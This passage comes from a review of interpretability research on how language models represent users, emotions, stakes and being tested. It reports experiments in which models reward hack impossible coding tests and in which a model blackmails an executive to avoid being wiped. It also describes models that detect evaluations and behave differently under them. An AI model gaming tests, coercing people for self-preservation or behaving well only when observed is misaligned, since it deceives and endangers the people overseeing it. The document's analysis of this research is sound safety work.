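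Bortoletto et al. also found that the representations are fragile. Changing the prompt altered how well probes could decode beliefs, even when the change should have helped the model. GPT-3.5's answers were similarly sensitive to an extra space in Ullman's stories. A belief may still be represented after the wording changes, because a model can store the same kind of information in different places for different texts, as the restaurant and café stories show. A probe fitted to one text would then miss it in the other. Either way, a good score on one set of prompts doesn't guarantee a good score on the next, which is a problem for anyone hoping to monitor a model with probes.

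### The person in the conversation

The shopkeeper who asks for help with a review is a user rather than a character in a story. She probably doesn't mention her age or income, but her message contains clues to them, which might help a model predict how an assistant would reply to her. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for this kind of information about users in LLaMa2Chat-13B, a chat model from Meta.

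The researchers found no suitable collection of conversations with users whose traits were known, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write 13,900 conversations between an assistant and an imaginary user of a given age group, gender, education level or socioeconomic status. GPT-4 then classified the traits from the text. Its labels matched the intended ones in 88% of the conversations for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status, but it couldn't reliably classify education.

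Chen and colleagues fitted two sets of linear probes. For the first, they added an unfinished sentence to the end of each conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and used the activation at its last token. For the second, they used the activation at the end of the user's last message. The second set is more informative about ordinary conversations, because the added sentence might lead the model to infer a trait that it otherwise wouldn't.

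| Trait | Accuracy after the added sentence | Accuracy after the user's message | Steering success, first set | Steering success, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% | 80% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 93% | 87% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 95% | 93% | 97% |

The probes could still detect the information without the added sentence, but slightly less accurately. They were more accurate in later layers, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that they weren't just picking up the raw text.

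But these accuracies were measured on new artificial conversations of the same kind, so they are evidence that traits can be decoded in such conversations, but not that this transfers to real ones. A language model asked to imagine an older woman or a poor man may well rely on stereotypes, and real users are likely to be harder to classify. The researchers also dropped a non-binary category, partly because the generated conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

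The researchers tested whether the model uses this information by steering it while it answered 30 questions per trait, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, once with its activations pushed towards, say, "male" and once towards "female". Steering succeeded if GPT-4 could tell which answer was which, so guessing would score 50%. The second set of probes was slightly less accurate at decoding but steered better on every trait, so the direction that best decodes a trait is not necessarily the one that most affects the answer.

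Steering could change the facts in an answer as well as its style. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers steered its representation of the user towards low socioeconomic status, it said that no direct flights were available. A user who saw only the second answer would have no reason to suspect that her apparent status had affected it.

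This is good evidence that the directions can influence answers, but it doesn't show how much the model's estimate of a user matters in everyday use. The researchers chose questions whose answers might well depend on the trait, and they chose how strongly to apply the directions. They also built the probes into a chatbot called TalkTuner, which displays the model's estimate of each trait and lets the user change it. Nineteen people tried it, most with a background in science or technology. They liked seeing the estimates, which helped them notice biased answers.

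*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) covers more traits and newer models, examining 13 user attributes, divided into 44 classes, in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B. The method compresses the model's activations into a smaller "user vector". Probes could decode the attributes from this vector almost as well as from the full activations, so the information about the user takes up relatively little space. The paper's steering test is more careful than Chen and colleagues' because it compares its directions with random vectors over the same range of strengths. This comparison matters because the strongest steering vectors were about twice as long as the average activation in two of the models.

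## How do models represent emotions, and do those representations change behaviour?

A user's mood, unlike her age or income, can change from one message to the next. The shopkeeper may be worried when she pastes in the review and relieved once she has an answer. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for representations of emotions like these in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They built emotion vectors, directions in the model's activations that each correspond to one emotion, and steered the model with some of them.

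### Making an emotion vector

The researchers started with 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence, for a total of 205,200 stories. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through what the characters did, said and thought. In one story for "desperate", a man whose rent check has bounced takes his games console to a pawn shop, chewing the inside of his cheek until he tastes blood. Without the ban, a vector for "desperate" might have detected little more than the word itself.

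The researchers then ran the stories back through the model. For each story, they averaged the activations over every token from the 50th onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then averaged over all 1,200 stories for each emotion and subtracted the average across all 171 emotions. The result is the vector for that emotion. The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of fiction by Claude. It should also remove most of the information about story topics, such as fences and pawn shops, because every emotion had the same topics.

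The vectors still picked up some things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers recorded the model's activations on emotionless dialogues about code, geography and similar subjects, and found the directions along which these activations varied most, called principal components. They took enough of these components to account for half of the variation and removed them from every emotion vector. For example, if the vector for "anxious" were (2, 2, 3) and neutral text varied mainly in the third number, removing that component would leave (2, 2, 0). The main findings also held without this step.

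### What the vectors detect

Claude wrote the stories on request, so Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vectors also worked on other text. They computed the vectors' activations on a large collection of documents and chat logs, and found that each vector was most active on passages that illustrated its emotion. They also calculated which tokens each vector would make more likely if it acted directly on the model's final step. For "desperate", these included "urgent" and "bankrupt", which suggests that the vector represents desperate circumstances as well as desperate feelings.

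In a better-controlled test, researchers varied only the dose in a user's message, "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain". They measured the vectors at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. Sofroniew and colleagues report in their summary of the work that as the dose rose to life-threatening levels, "afraid" became more active and "calm" less active. Since only the number changed, the vectors can't have been responding to emotional vocabulary.

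In another version, the user feels great, has taken either 1,000 or 8,000 mg, and asks for help getting more. The early layers showed no clear difference between the two doses. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the dangerous dose, even while the model was still processing the user's cheerful message, and the difference was largest just before the reply. The vector seems to have reflected the danger of the situation, and it can't have been tracking the user's mood, since the user wasn't afraid. A probe for danger might give the same result, though, so the test doesn't establish that the model represents fear separately from danger.

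As one would expect, the vectors for fear and anxiety point in similar directions, and those for joy and sadness point in roughly opposite ones. The researchers computed the principal components of all 171 vectors to find the main differences among them. The first component accounts for 26% of the variation and runs from panic to joy. The second accounts for 15% and separates serene or reflective states from angry or playful ones.

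Psychologists have long described human emotions with a similar pair of dimensions, valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is). People had rated 45 of the listed emotions in an earlier study. Across those 45, the first component correlated with the valence ratings at 0.81, and the second correlated with the arousal ratings at 0.66.

This match is evidence that the model has learned how emotions relate to one another, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that knowledge. People write about joy and excitement in similar contexts, so even a simple program that records which words appear together would probably place the two close to each other. Sofroniew and colleagues make the same point, and treat the geometry as a check that the vectors are sensible.

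### Whose emotion is it?

To separate the user's emotion from the Assistant's, the researchers wrote eight prompts in which the two should differ. In one, the user has put all their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency. The researchers scored the emotion vectors at the end of the user's message and again at the colon before the reply. The two sets of scores barely correlated (0.11). The scores at the colon predicted the emotional content of the reply's first 20 tokens much better than those at the end of the message (0.87, compared with 0.59). The score for "loving" rose at the colon for all eight prompts, whatever the user's mood.

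So the same vector can apply to the user at one token and to the Assistant, or somebody they mention, a few tokens later. The researchers wrote sentences about two people with different emotions, followed by a sentence that refers back to both. At a word such as "her", the vector for the emotion of the person it referred to became active again in the later layers, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. This resembles the lookbacks in the restaurant stories.

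In a conversation, a model also has to represent the emotion of whoever isn't speaking. Claude wrote dialogues in which a human and an AI assistant were each given a randomly chosen emotion, and the researchers built separate vectors for each party's emotion during the human's turns and during the assistant's turns. The vector for an angry human on the human's turn was very similar to the vector for an angry assistant on the assistant's turn. But the vectors for the current speaker's anger and the other speaker's anger were nearly at right angles, so a probe for one would mostly miss the other.

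Calling the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2" produced much the same vectors, so the model seems to organise emotions by who is speaking. The researchers found no set of emotion vectors reserved for the Assistant, but they can't rule out that one exists.

The vectors for the other speaker also contain some information about how to respond. When the researchers greeted the model with "Hi, Claude", it offered reassurance if they added the vector for a frightened other speaker and apologised if they added the one for an angry other speaker. The angry-speaker vector is most similar to the present-speaker vectors for "sorry", "guilty" and "docile", but the vector for a nervous other speaker is closest to "impatient" and "grumpy". Claude wrote the dialogues, and some pairs of emotions may have been easier for it to write than others, which could account for part of this pattern.

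### The search for a lasting mood

The emotion vectors track the emotion that matters for the text at hand. If Claude writes a story about a frightened character, they temporarily track the character's fear. A person who has just had terrible news, by contrast, stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence.

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a separate, lasting representation of a speaker's mood. They generated dialogues with an introduction that said how one character felt. Depending on the dialogue, the character then showed the emotion, hid it, discussed something neutral, told a story about different emotions or talked about another person's feelings. The researchers trained a probe to identify the character's stated emotion from 15 options. On new dialogues of the same kinds, its accuracy ranged from 39% to 83%, compared with about 7% for random guessing.

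The probe failed on ordinary documents. The passages that activated it most had little recognisable emotional content, and its activations were very weak. It had probably learned quirks of the artificial dialogues. A researcher who had tested it only on held-out dialogues could easily have concluded that it detected a hidden mood.

The failure doesn't prove that the model has no lasting representation of mood, since it might store one in a form that a linear probe can't read. The model might also work without one, because attention lets it look up earlier parts of the conversation when they are relevant. In that case, an Assistant that sounds gloomy for a whole conversation would be repeatedly retrieving the reasons for gloom, so a steady tone is poor evidence of a continuous internal state.

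The search also found what the researchers call emotion deflection vectors. These are active when the context implies an emotion that the speaker doesn't express, as when somebody with good reason to be furious says "I am not angry". When users insulted the Assistant and it replied calmly, the vector for deflected anger was active and the ordinary "angry" vector was not. When the researchers used the deflection vector for fear to steer a story about a man who owed $30,000 to somebody threatening to kill him, the man said that he wasn't afraid of anything. This suggests that the deflection vectors represent leaving an emotion unexpressed, rather than the emotion itself under the surface.

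### Before and after post-training

The emotion vectors apply to any character, so the model probably learned them during pretraining. Sofroniew and colleagues checked this by applying the same vectors to the base model, and found broadly similar activation patterns.

Post-training made the model's representations of "brooding", "gloomy" and "reflective" more active just before the Assistant's replies, and those of "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful" less active. The change was similar for neutral and emotionally charged questions. The model's tone changed in the same direction. When told it was basically perfect, the base model wrote that it was flattered, while the post-trained model wrote that such praise made it a bit uncomfortable. Training away flattery may have made the Assistant more sombre in general.

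### Steering preferences and tone

To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers steered the model by adding them to its activations. They express steering strength as a fraction of the average activation's length, so at a strength of 0.5 the added vector is half that length.

One experiment measured the model's preferences by having it choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64. The researchers turned its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Admitting uncertainty scored 2,885, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score lower (−0.74).

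The researchers then steered the model while it processed the descriptions of half the activities. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a 212-point advantage means that the model would choose the steered activity about 77% of the time over one it had previously liked equally. Across the 35 emotions tested, the vectors that best predicted the model's preferences also tended to change them most.

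The base model showed much the same relationship between emotion vectors and preferences. Its choices differed mainly on dangerous activities, which scored far lower after post-training. Being free from human oversight, for example, fell from 1,619 to 620. The link between positive emotions and preference therefore seems to come mostly from pretraining.

But these steering effects were all measured at a strength of 0.5, which may have changed how the model interpreted the activities. When the researchers steered it with "blissful" at 0.3 and asked it to describe defrauding elderly people, it called this "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, it wrote about brightening someone's day and didn't mention fraud. Some of the 212 points may therefore come from the model misreading the options rather than from a change in its preferences.

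Weaker steering still changed the tone of the Assistant's advice. In one prompt, a user believes their paintings predict disasters. Without steering, the model politely suggested coincidence and proposed that the user paint something specific, date it and see what happens. With "loving" added at 0.1, it told the user to treat the paintings as a gift. With "loving" subtracted, it made much the same case as the unsteered model, but more bluntly. With "calm" subtracted, it swore and ordered the user to see a psychiatrist immediately.

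The same trade-off appeared across the researchers' tests of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made the model more sycophantic, while subtracting any of them made it less sycophantic but harsher. Adjusting one of these vectors won't be enough for a developer who wants an assistant that is both kind and honest.

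### Cheating and blackmail

One of the impossible coding tasks asks for a function that adds up a list of 100,000 numbers in a ten-thousandth of a second. Python's built-in function takes about five times as long. However, the numbers in each test list happen to be evenly spaced, so a function can find their total almost instantly by multiplying half the number of items by the sum of the first and last.

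In one steered run, the model wrote a function that checks only the first ten numbers and uses the formula if they are evenly spaced. This is reward hacking, since the function passes the tests but would give the wrong total for a list such as 0 to 9 followed by 999.

In an unsteered run where the model cheated, the "desperate" vector became more active as the model's attempts failed, was especially active when the model considered the shortcut, and became less active once the tests passed. Steering experiments tested whether the vector helps cause cheating. Across seven tasks, the rate of reward hacking rose from about 5% with "desperate" at a steering strength of −0.1 to about 70% at +0.1. With "calm", it fell from about 65% to 10% over the same range. These figures compare steering in opposite directions, so they don't show how much adding "desperate" increased cheating over the unsteered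 model's rate.

In the blackmail scenario, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company that is about to wipe it and install a newer system. Alex reads in the company's emails that Kyle, the only person who can stop the wipe, is having an affair.

The table gives the rates for this scenario and for the list-summing task, at half the maximum strength.

| Steering (strength 0.05) | Blackmails Kyle | Cheats on the list task |
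|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| "Desperate" added | 72% | 100% |
| "Desperate" subtracted | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" added | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" subtracted | 66% | 100% |

The blackmail tests used an earlier, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The final version showed so much evaluation awareness (recognition that it was probably being tested) that it never blackmailed anyone in this scenario. The 22% blackmail rate therefore does not estimate how the released model behaves.

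When the researchers added "desperate", Alex dwelt on how few minutes remained and concluded that a threat was the only chance of survival. Subtracting "calm" produced pages of panicked text in capital letters. The steered models still worked out who could stop the wipe and what he wanted to keep secret, so the steering had not simply disrupted their processing.

Adding "angry" raised the blackmail rate up to a strength of about 0.025, after which the rate fell. At 0.1, Alex told the whole company about the affair, which gave up the leverage over Kyle and so did not count as blackmail. Subtracting "calm" at 0.1 often had the same result. A lower blackmail rate therefore did not always mean that the model's conduct had improved.

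Positive and negative emotions sometimes had similar effects. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Subtracting "nervous" increased it, and the model's reasoning became confident, with few of its usual moral reservations. This is evidence against the idea that developers could make a model safer just by making it less anxious.

### What the steering does and doesn't establish

Sofroniew and colleagues report no comparison with random vectors for their blackmail and coding experiments, so it's hard to know how much the rates would have changed if they had pushed the activations in an arbitrary direction.

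This matters most for the reductions in blackmail. "Happy", "sad" and "calm" are very different emotions, but adding any of them lowered the rate. Blackmail requires several steps of planning, so perhaps many kinds of disturbance would interrupt it. The increases are harder to explain this way, because a random disturbance seems unlikely to make a model produce coherent threats three times as often.

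The emotion deflection vectors provide a partial control. Steering with them had modest or insignificant effects on blackmail, which suggests that not every large change to the activations affects how often the model blackmails. The "desperate" and "calm" vectors also had opposite effects, as one would expect if the directions themselves were important. A random-vector test would still be valuable, and would have required few resources compared with the rest of the study.

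Even if the "desperate" direction causes the behaviour, it may represent something other than desperation, such as urgency or a situation with few options left. When a user asked about mixing cocaine and alcohol, the direction was most active where the Assistant urged the user to contact a doctor or a helpline. Either interpretation would help to explain blackmail with seven minutes to go without referring to an emotion. Banning emotion words from the stories doesn't rule out these interpretations, since a story about a desperate person will nearly always describe an urgent problem.

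Steering is also artificial because it adds the same vector throughout a task, whereas an emotion vector's natural activation varies from token to token. To see whether this natural variation matters, the researchers ran six versions of the blackmail prompt 50 times each. Versions that produced more blackmail tended to have higher "desperate" activation and lower "calm" activation, even before the model began its reply. This fits the steering results, but six prompts are very few, and a more threatening prompt could raise both "desperate" activation and the blackmail rate without the activation causing the blackmail.

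For the same reason, these experiments don't show whether the shopkeeper's plea will work. Her sentence about her career might activate several emotion vectors, but perhaps too weakly to affect the answer. To find out, a researcher would need to measure how much the sentence changes those activations, then undo that change and see whether the model returns to the answer it gives without the sentence.

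The behavioural evidence is also narrow. The blackmail rates in the table come from one scenario, and the cheating rates from one of seven coding tasks. Anthropic tested its own model and does not release the model's parameters, so outside researchers can't repeat the steering on it. Sofroniew and colleagues expect that many representations besides emotion vectors are involved in blackmail and reward hacking. The most secure conclusion is that directions associated with certain emotions can strongly affect this model's behaviour in these tests.

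### Emotions in other models

Researchers had found emotion representations in other models before the Claude study. Tak and colleagues (2025) studied open-weight models and identified directions for the emotions that a model infers in the characters it reads about. This inference took place mainly in the middle layers. Wang and colleagues (2025) identified neurons and attention heads that contribute to emotional writing, and changed the emotional content of the output by intervening on them.

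Sofroniew and colleagues describe Wang's study as notable for its depth. They did less to trace the individual components involved, and concentrated on what the vectors respond to and on effects beyond emotional tone. The two kinds of work complement each other. Tracing components can show how a model produces angry prose, but experiments such as measuring the blackmail rate are needed to find out whether anger affects its decisions, and those experiments don't identify the components responsible.

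Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, rebuilt the vectors in Google's Gemma 2 27B. He used the same 171 emotions, topics and prompts, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a new set of 205,200 stories. He read 300 of them and judged that 298 clearly showed the intended emotion. He kept every choice the original study had specified, so that he couldn't adjust the method to make the two models agree.

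| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Variation along the first component | 26% | 26.7% |
| Variation along the second component | 15% | 13.4% |
| Correlation of the first with valence | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Correlation of the second with arousal | 0.66 | 0.67 |

The arousal figures are almost identical, but Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated. He required each dimension to hold up with smaller sets of emotions and at different depths in the model. Valence met both requirements, but arousal appeared only with all 171 emotions and in the later layers. The families of emotions were also somewhat unstable, since about a third of the emotions changed groups when he repeated the grouping from different random starting points.

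Hollowell also tested how much of the geometry comes from individual words. Before its first layer, a model represents each token as an embedding, a list of numbers that doesn't depend on the surrounding text. The embeddings alone gave a correlation of 0.48 with human ratings of valence, which supports Sofroniew and colleagues' suspicion that much of the structure is simple. For arousal, the correlation rose from 0.18 in the embeddings to 0.67 about two-thirds of the way through the model, so processing context seems to matter more for arousal than for valence.

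His results are also a reason to be careful with the examples often shown in this research, which shade the words that activate a vector. At least 52% of the Gemma vectors had their highest activation on a token with no conceptual content of its own. Even when a document contained the vector's emotion word, activation peaked on that word only 6.1% of the time. The surrounding passage was usually relevant, but the token with the highest activation was a poor guide to what the vector represented.

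Gemma 2 27B is a base model, so it has no Assistant persona. Finding similar geometry in it strengthens the case that models learn about emotions in pretraining. But Claude wrote the stories for both studies, so some of the agreement may come from the way Claude portrays emotions. Hollowell cites van der Ben and colleagues (2026) on the general problem that the origin of the text limits what one can conclude from the vectors. He also reports Jeong's (2026) finding that technical choices can reduce the agreement between studies to a correlation of 0.02 or 0.03, which is practically none.

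Hollowell did not try to replicate the behavioural effects. Another model's emotion representations could be arranged in the same way without any connection between "desperate" and cheating. Steering experiments on other models provide some evidence that emotion representations affect behaviour, but they measured different outcomes. Zou and colleagues found that steering with emotion directions could change how often a model refused requests, and Wang and colleagues used steering to change the emotional content of a model's writing.

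A direct replication would need an open model that already cheats or blackmails some of the time. If its rate without steering were close to zero, a "calm" vector could hardly lower it, and the experiment could test only whether steering raises the rate, which is half of the original result.

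## Do models represent how much is at stake and whether the situation is real?

The "desperate" direction in Claude may represent a situation with few options left as much as an emotion. Researchers have also looked for a representation of the stakes themselves. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) defines an interaction as high-stakes if its text indicates that the model's output or actions could have substantial real-world consequences. By this definition, the stakes depend on the situation, not on how strongly the user feels about it.

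The researchers had GPT-4o write pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, about the same broad subject and type of person. GPT-4o then wrote a message for each situation, keeping the tone, length, language and style the same within a pair. In one low-stakes message, the writer complains that everyone is waiting "in agony" while friends argue about where to have dinner. GPT-4o also scored the stakes of every message from 1 to 10, and the researchers dropped those between 4 and 7, which left about 8,000 messages.

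The researchers fitted probes to the activations at layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen high-stakes text above a randomly chosen low-stakes one, so guessing would give 0.5. Their main probe scored above 0.99 on new synthetic messages. It averaged 0.916 on six other collections, including medical reports and social media posts about mental health. A probe on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.887.

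This is good evidence of transfer, since the other collections differ from the training data in vocabulary, length and subject. However, GPT-4o labelled all the texts, so the probe may have learned GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes. When the researchers labelled a sample themselves, they agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time and with one another 78% of the time. The probe can separate very serious situations from trivial ones, but because the researchers left texts with ambiguous stakes out of the other collections, we don't know how well it tracks degrees of seriousness in between.

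### Consequences or alarming words?

A probe could do well by detecting length, an anxious tone or words such as "crisis" rather than the stakes. Matching the messages within each pair makes length and tone poor cues. McKenzie and colleagues also trained probes on one kind of message, such as angry ones, and tested them on another. They found no significant effect on accuracy.

Vocabulary was harder to control. The researchers removed messages dominated by telltale words, but a classifier that used only word counts could still label 88.9% of the training data correctly. A stronger word-count classifier did much worse than the probe on the other collections, so the probe must detect more than individual words, though it does seem to rely on them sometimes. It rated a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but its rating changed when the researchers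 deleted "emergency".

The paired messages also differ in topic. In one pair, a coastal community wants to stop a chemical plant from illegally discharging waste, while a teacher wants to revive her students' interest in composting. Both writers are anxious and both messages concern the environment, but a probe for pollution or crime could still tell them apart.

A stricter test would change the consequences and almost nothing else. Suppose a shopkeeper writes, "A customer with a nut allergy wants to eat this salad. It contains almonds. Should I sell it to her?" Changing "almonds" to "prawns" removes the danger. A probe could pass this test just by detecting almonds, so the test also needs a customer with a shellfish allergy, for whom the prawns are the danger. The last column gives the scores from an imaginary probe that adds 4 points for "nut allergy", 2 for "shellfish allergy", 3 for "almonds"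 and 1 for "prawns".

| Allergy | Ingredient | Dangerous to eat? | Word-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nut | Almonds | Yes | 7 |
| Nut | Prawns | No | 5 |
| Shellfish | Almonds | No | 5 |
| Shellfish | Prawns | Yes | 3 |

The dangerous and harmless versions both average 5. Any probe that just adds up points for individual words will give both sets the same average, because each word appears once in a dangerous version and once in a harmless one. If the McKenzie probe scored the dangerous versions higher, the model must have combined the allergy with the ingredient.

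The probe might still have detected only that the ingredient matches the allergy. To check, the researcher could change "eat" to "photograph" in all four versions. The ingredient would still match the allergy in two of them, but nobody would be in danger, so the gap in scores should disappear. If it doesn't, the probe is detecting the match and not its consequences. The Tylenol test in Claude is similar because only the dose changes, although a probe that only detects large numbers might also pass it.

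McKenzie and colleagues did not test whether the model uses the information about stakes. *Representation Without Control* (2026), a study of gambling decisions, shows why that needs a separate test. It compares realized gains and losses with ones that exist only on paper, and a direction in the model's activations tracked this difference. Across all prompts, each increase of one standard deviation along the direction was associated with a wager 84 Swiss francs larger. After controlling for features of the prompts, such as the subject and the amount of money, the difference fell to 5 francs and was no longer significant. Within matched pairs, a larger change along the direction did not predict a larger change in the wager (a correlation of 0.07), so the original association came from differences between the prompts.

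### A stated stake need not be believed

Even a perfect probe for consequences would not show whether the model treats them as real. A model can represent the danger to a character in a thriller without treating the story as real. It could likewise represent both that the salad would harm the customer and that the prompt is an exam question with no actual customer. The stated stake is what depends on the answer according to the prompt, while the believed stake is what the model treats as actually depending on it.

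It's hard to say what belief means for a language model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) uses a practical definition from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it does. By this definition, a model believes the salad customer is real if it behaves across a range of situations as though she could be hurt. One careful warning about allergies isn't enough to show this, since a model may give the same warning in an exam.

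Describing a choice as real doesn't guarantee that a model treats it as real. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) compares abstract choices between payoffs with detailed decisions that supposedly have real consequences, such as whether to plant an experimental drought-resistant crop or a traditional one. The paper takes no position on whether the models treat any of these decisions as real. The added detail also changes the problem, because a sensible person might take more risk with points in a game than with a harvest.

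### Can a model recognise a test?

Most research on whether models treat a situation as real concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. The simplest way to measure it is to show a model transcripts and ask which come from tests, as *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) did. The best models had an AUROC of about 0.83, compared with about 0.92 for people, according to *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026). These models can tell tests from real use fairly well when asked, but they may not do so unprompted, and the question itself suggests a test.

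*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the activations of Llama-3.3-70B distinguish tests from deployment. The researchers built a direction from opposite answers to questions about whether the model was in a test. On a separate set of test and deployment prompts, the resulting probe scored an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. They chose the best of 80 layers using the same prompts, which probably inflated the probe's score somewhat.

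The researchers then applied the probe to tests of deception. It classified every prompt in a set about insider trading as test-like, along with 94% of those in a set about deliberately underperforming and 81% of those in a set of role-play scenarios. The figure was only 37% for a set called AI Liar, whose prompts are short and resemble real situations.

Devbunova's experiments give a reason to doubt such percentages. She fitted a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chats, then had another model rewrite some of the chats as benchmark-style problems, such as multiple-choice questions. The probe classified 94.5% of these as tests, although they came from real users, because it had learned to recognise the format. When she fitted a new probe on tests and chats in both formats, the error fell to 7.2%.

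The new probe also correctly identified every conversational test prompt, but these all came from one collection of dialogues, so it may have learned to recognise that collection. Nguyen and colleagues built their direction differently, so Devbunova's result doesn't refute theirs, but it does mean that controlling for length and special characters was not enough.

A model may also represent that it is being tested without saying so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared internal representations of being tested with signs of evaluation awareness in the outputs of six open-weight models. They built a direction in each model's activations from pairs such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At the best layer of every model, this direction separated real conversations from an honesty test with an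 AUROC above 0.7. But at least 93.9% of each model's outputs on the honesty test gave no sign of evaluation awareness. Prompts that scored as more test-like were barely more likely to produce such a sign (the correlation was always below 0.19). Steering the models towards the "evaluator" end of the direction did make them mention tests more.

So a researcher can't assume that a model believes a scenario is real just because it doesn't question it, and a probe may not reveal whether it does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests ten probes on a model built for studying unspoken awareness of being evaluated. The best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks. Directions derived from contrasting prompts, like the one Heidari and colleagues used, had medians between 0.45 and 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

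### Evidence from newer models

Developers now report evaluation awareness in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's capabilities and safety tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 expresses it significantly more often than earlier models did. *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives figures based on the model's activations as well as its text. Anthropic found signs that the model suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. Clear signs appeared only in the activations in 6.5% of individual turns, only in the text in 0.8%, and in both in 0.3%. If these readings are correct, checking only the text would miss about six in seven of these turns.

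Evaluation awareness has also risen in Chinese models, from near zero to almost the level of US models within a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

These suspicions limit what tests can establish. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes Apollo Research, which tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Apollo concluded that because the model recognised tests so often, its low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its alignment tests.

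Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar cases from real coding sessions. The models respected warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, even though they mentioned a test in 57% to 84% of the test runs and only 5% to 24% of the real cases.

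How the models interpreted the test may explain part of this. They succeeded in 61.3% of the runs where they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, and in 22.8% of those where they mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. A model that made this mistake might ignore a genuine warning because it looks like a trick. However, the researchers did not assign these interpretations, so clearer warnings could have made both the correct interpretation and the right behaviour more likely. The test cases also only approximately matched the real ones.

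Models can also mistake a real situation for a simulation and so fail to recognize that the stakes are real. The publication Transformer quotes the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, as saying that some models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated in earlier security incidents.

### Telling indifference from disbelief

Suppose a researcher tells a model that somebody will die if it mislabels a review, and the model's accuracy doesn't change. The model may be indifferent to stakes, or it may respond to stakes but not believe this threat. Few real requests to label a review involve a death, so the threat itself suggests that the request is a test. OpenAI found that more capable models more easily notice obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour, according to Infobae. A model may therefore find a threat less believable as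 the stated stakes rise, which makes trials with large tips and severe threats harder to interpret.

A better experiment would vary the size of the stake and its credibility separately. The researcher could ask the model to check a salad's label against a long list of ingredients from the supplier. The customer would dislike almonds in the low-stakes version and be allergic to them in the high-stakes version. Half the prompts in each version would look like ordinary messages from a shop, and half would contain signs of a test. The researcher would compare how much mentioning the allergy improves accuracy in the ordinary prompts and in the test-like ones.

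| Looks like a real shop | Looks like a test | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy improves | No change | The model responds to stakes it believes |
| Accuracy improves | Accuracy improves | The wording has an effect even without belief |
| No change | No change | Indifference, if the model believed the realistic version |

The task must be hard enough to leave room for improvement. Otherwise, a model already doing its best would look indifferent to the stakes. The last row also requires separate evidence of whether the model believes the situation is real. The researcher could look for suspicion in the model's written reasoning and in its activations, using probes that have passed a matched-format test like Devbunova's.

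Experiments that signal to a model that it is being tested also need controls. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while for Fable 5.1 it fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative. Fable 5.2 may have behaved differently because it believed it was being tested, or it may have taken the mention of behaviour as a hint to behave well. Repeating the experiment with a line saying that the benchmark measures speed would help to separate these explanations.

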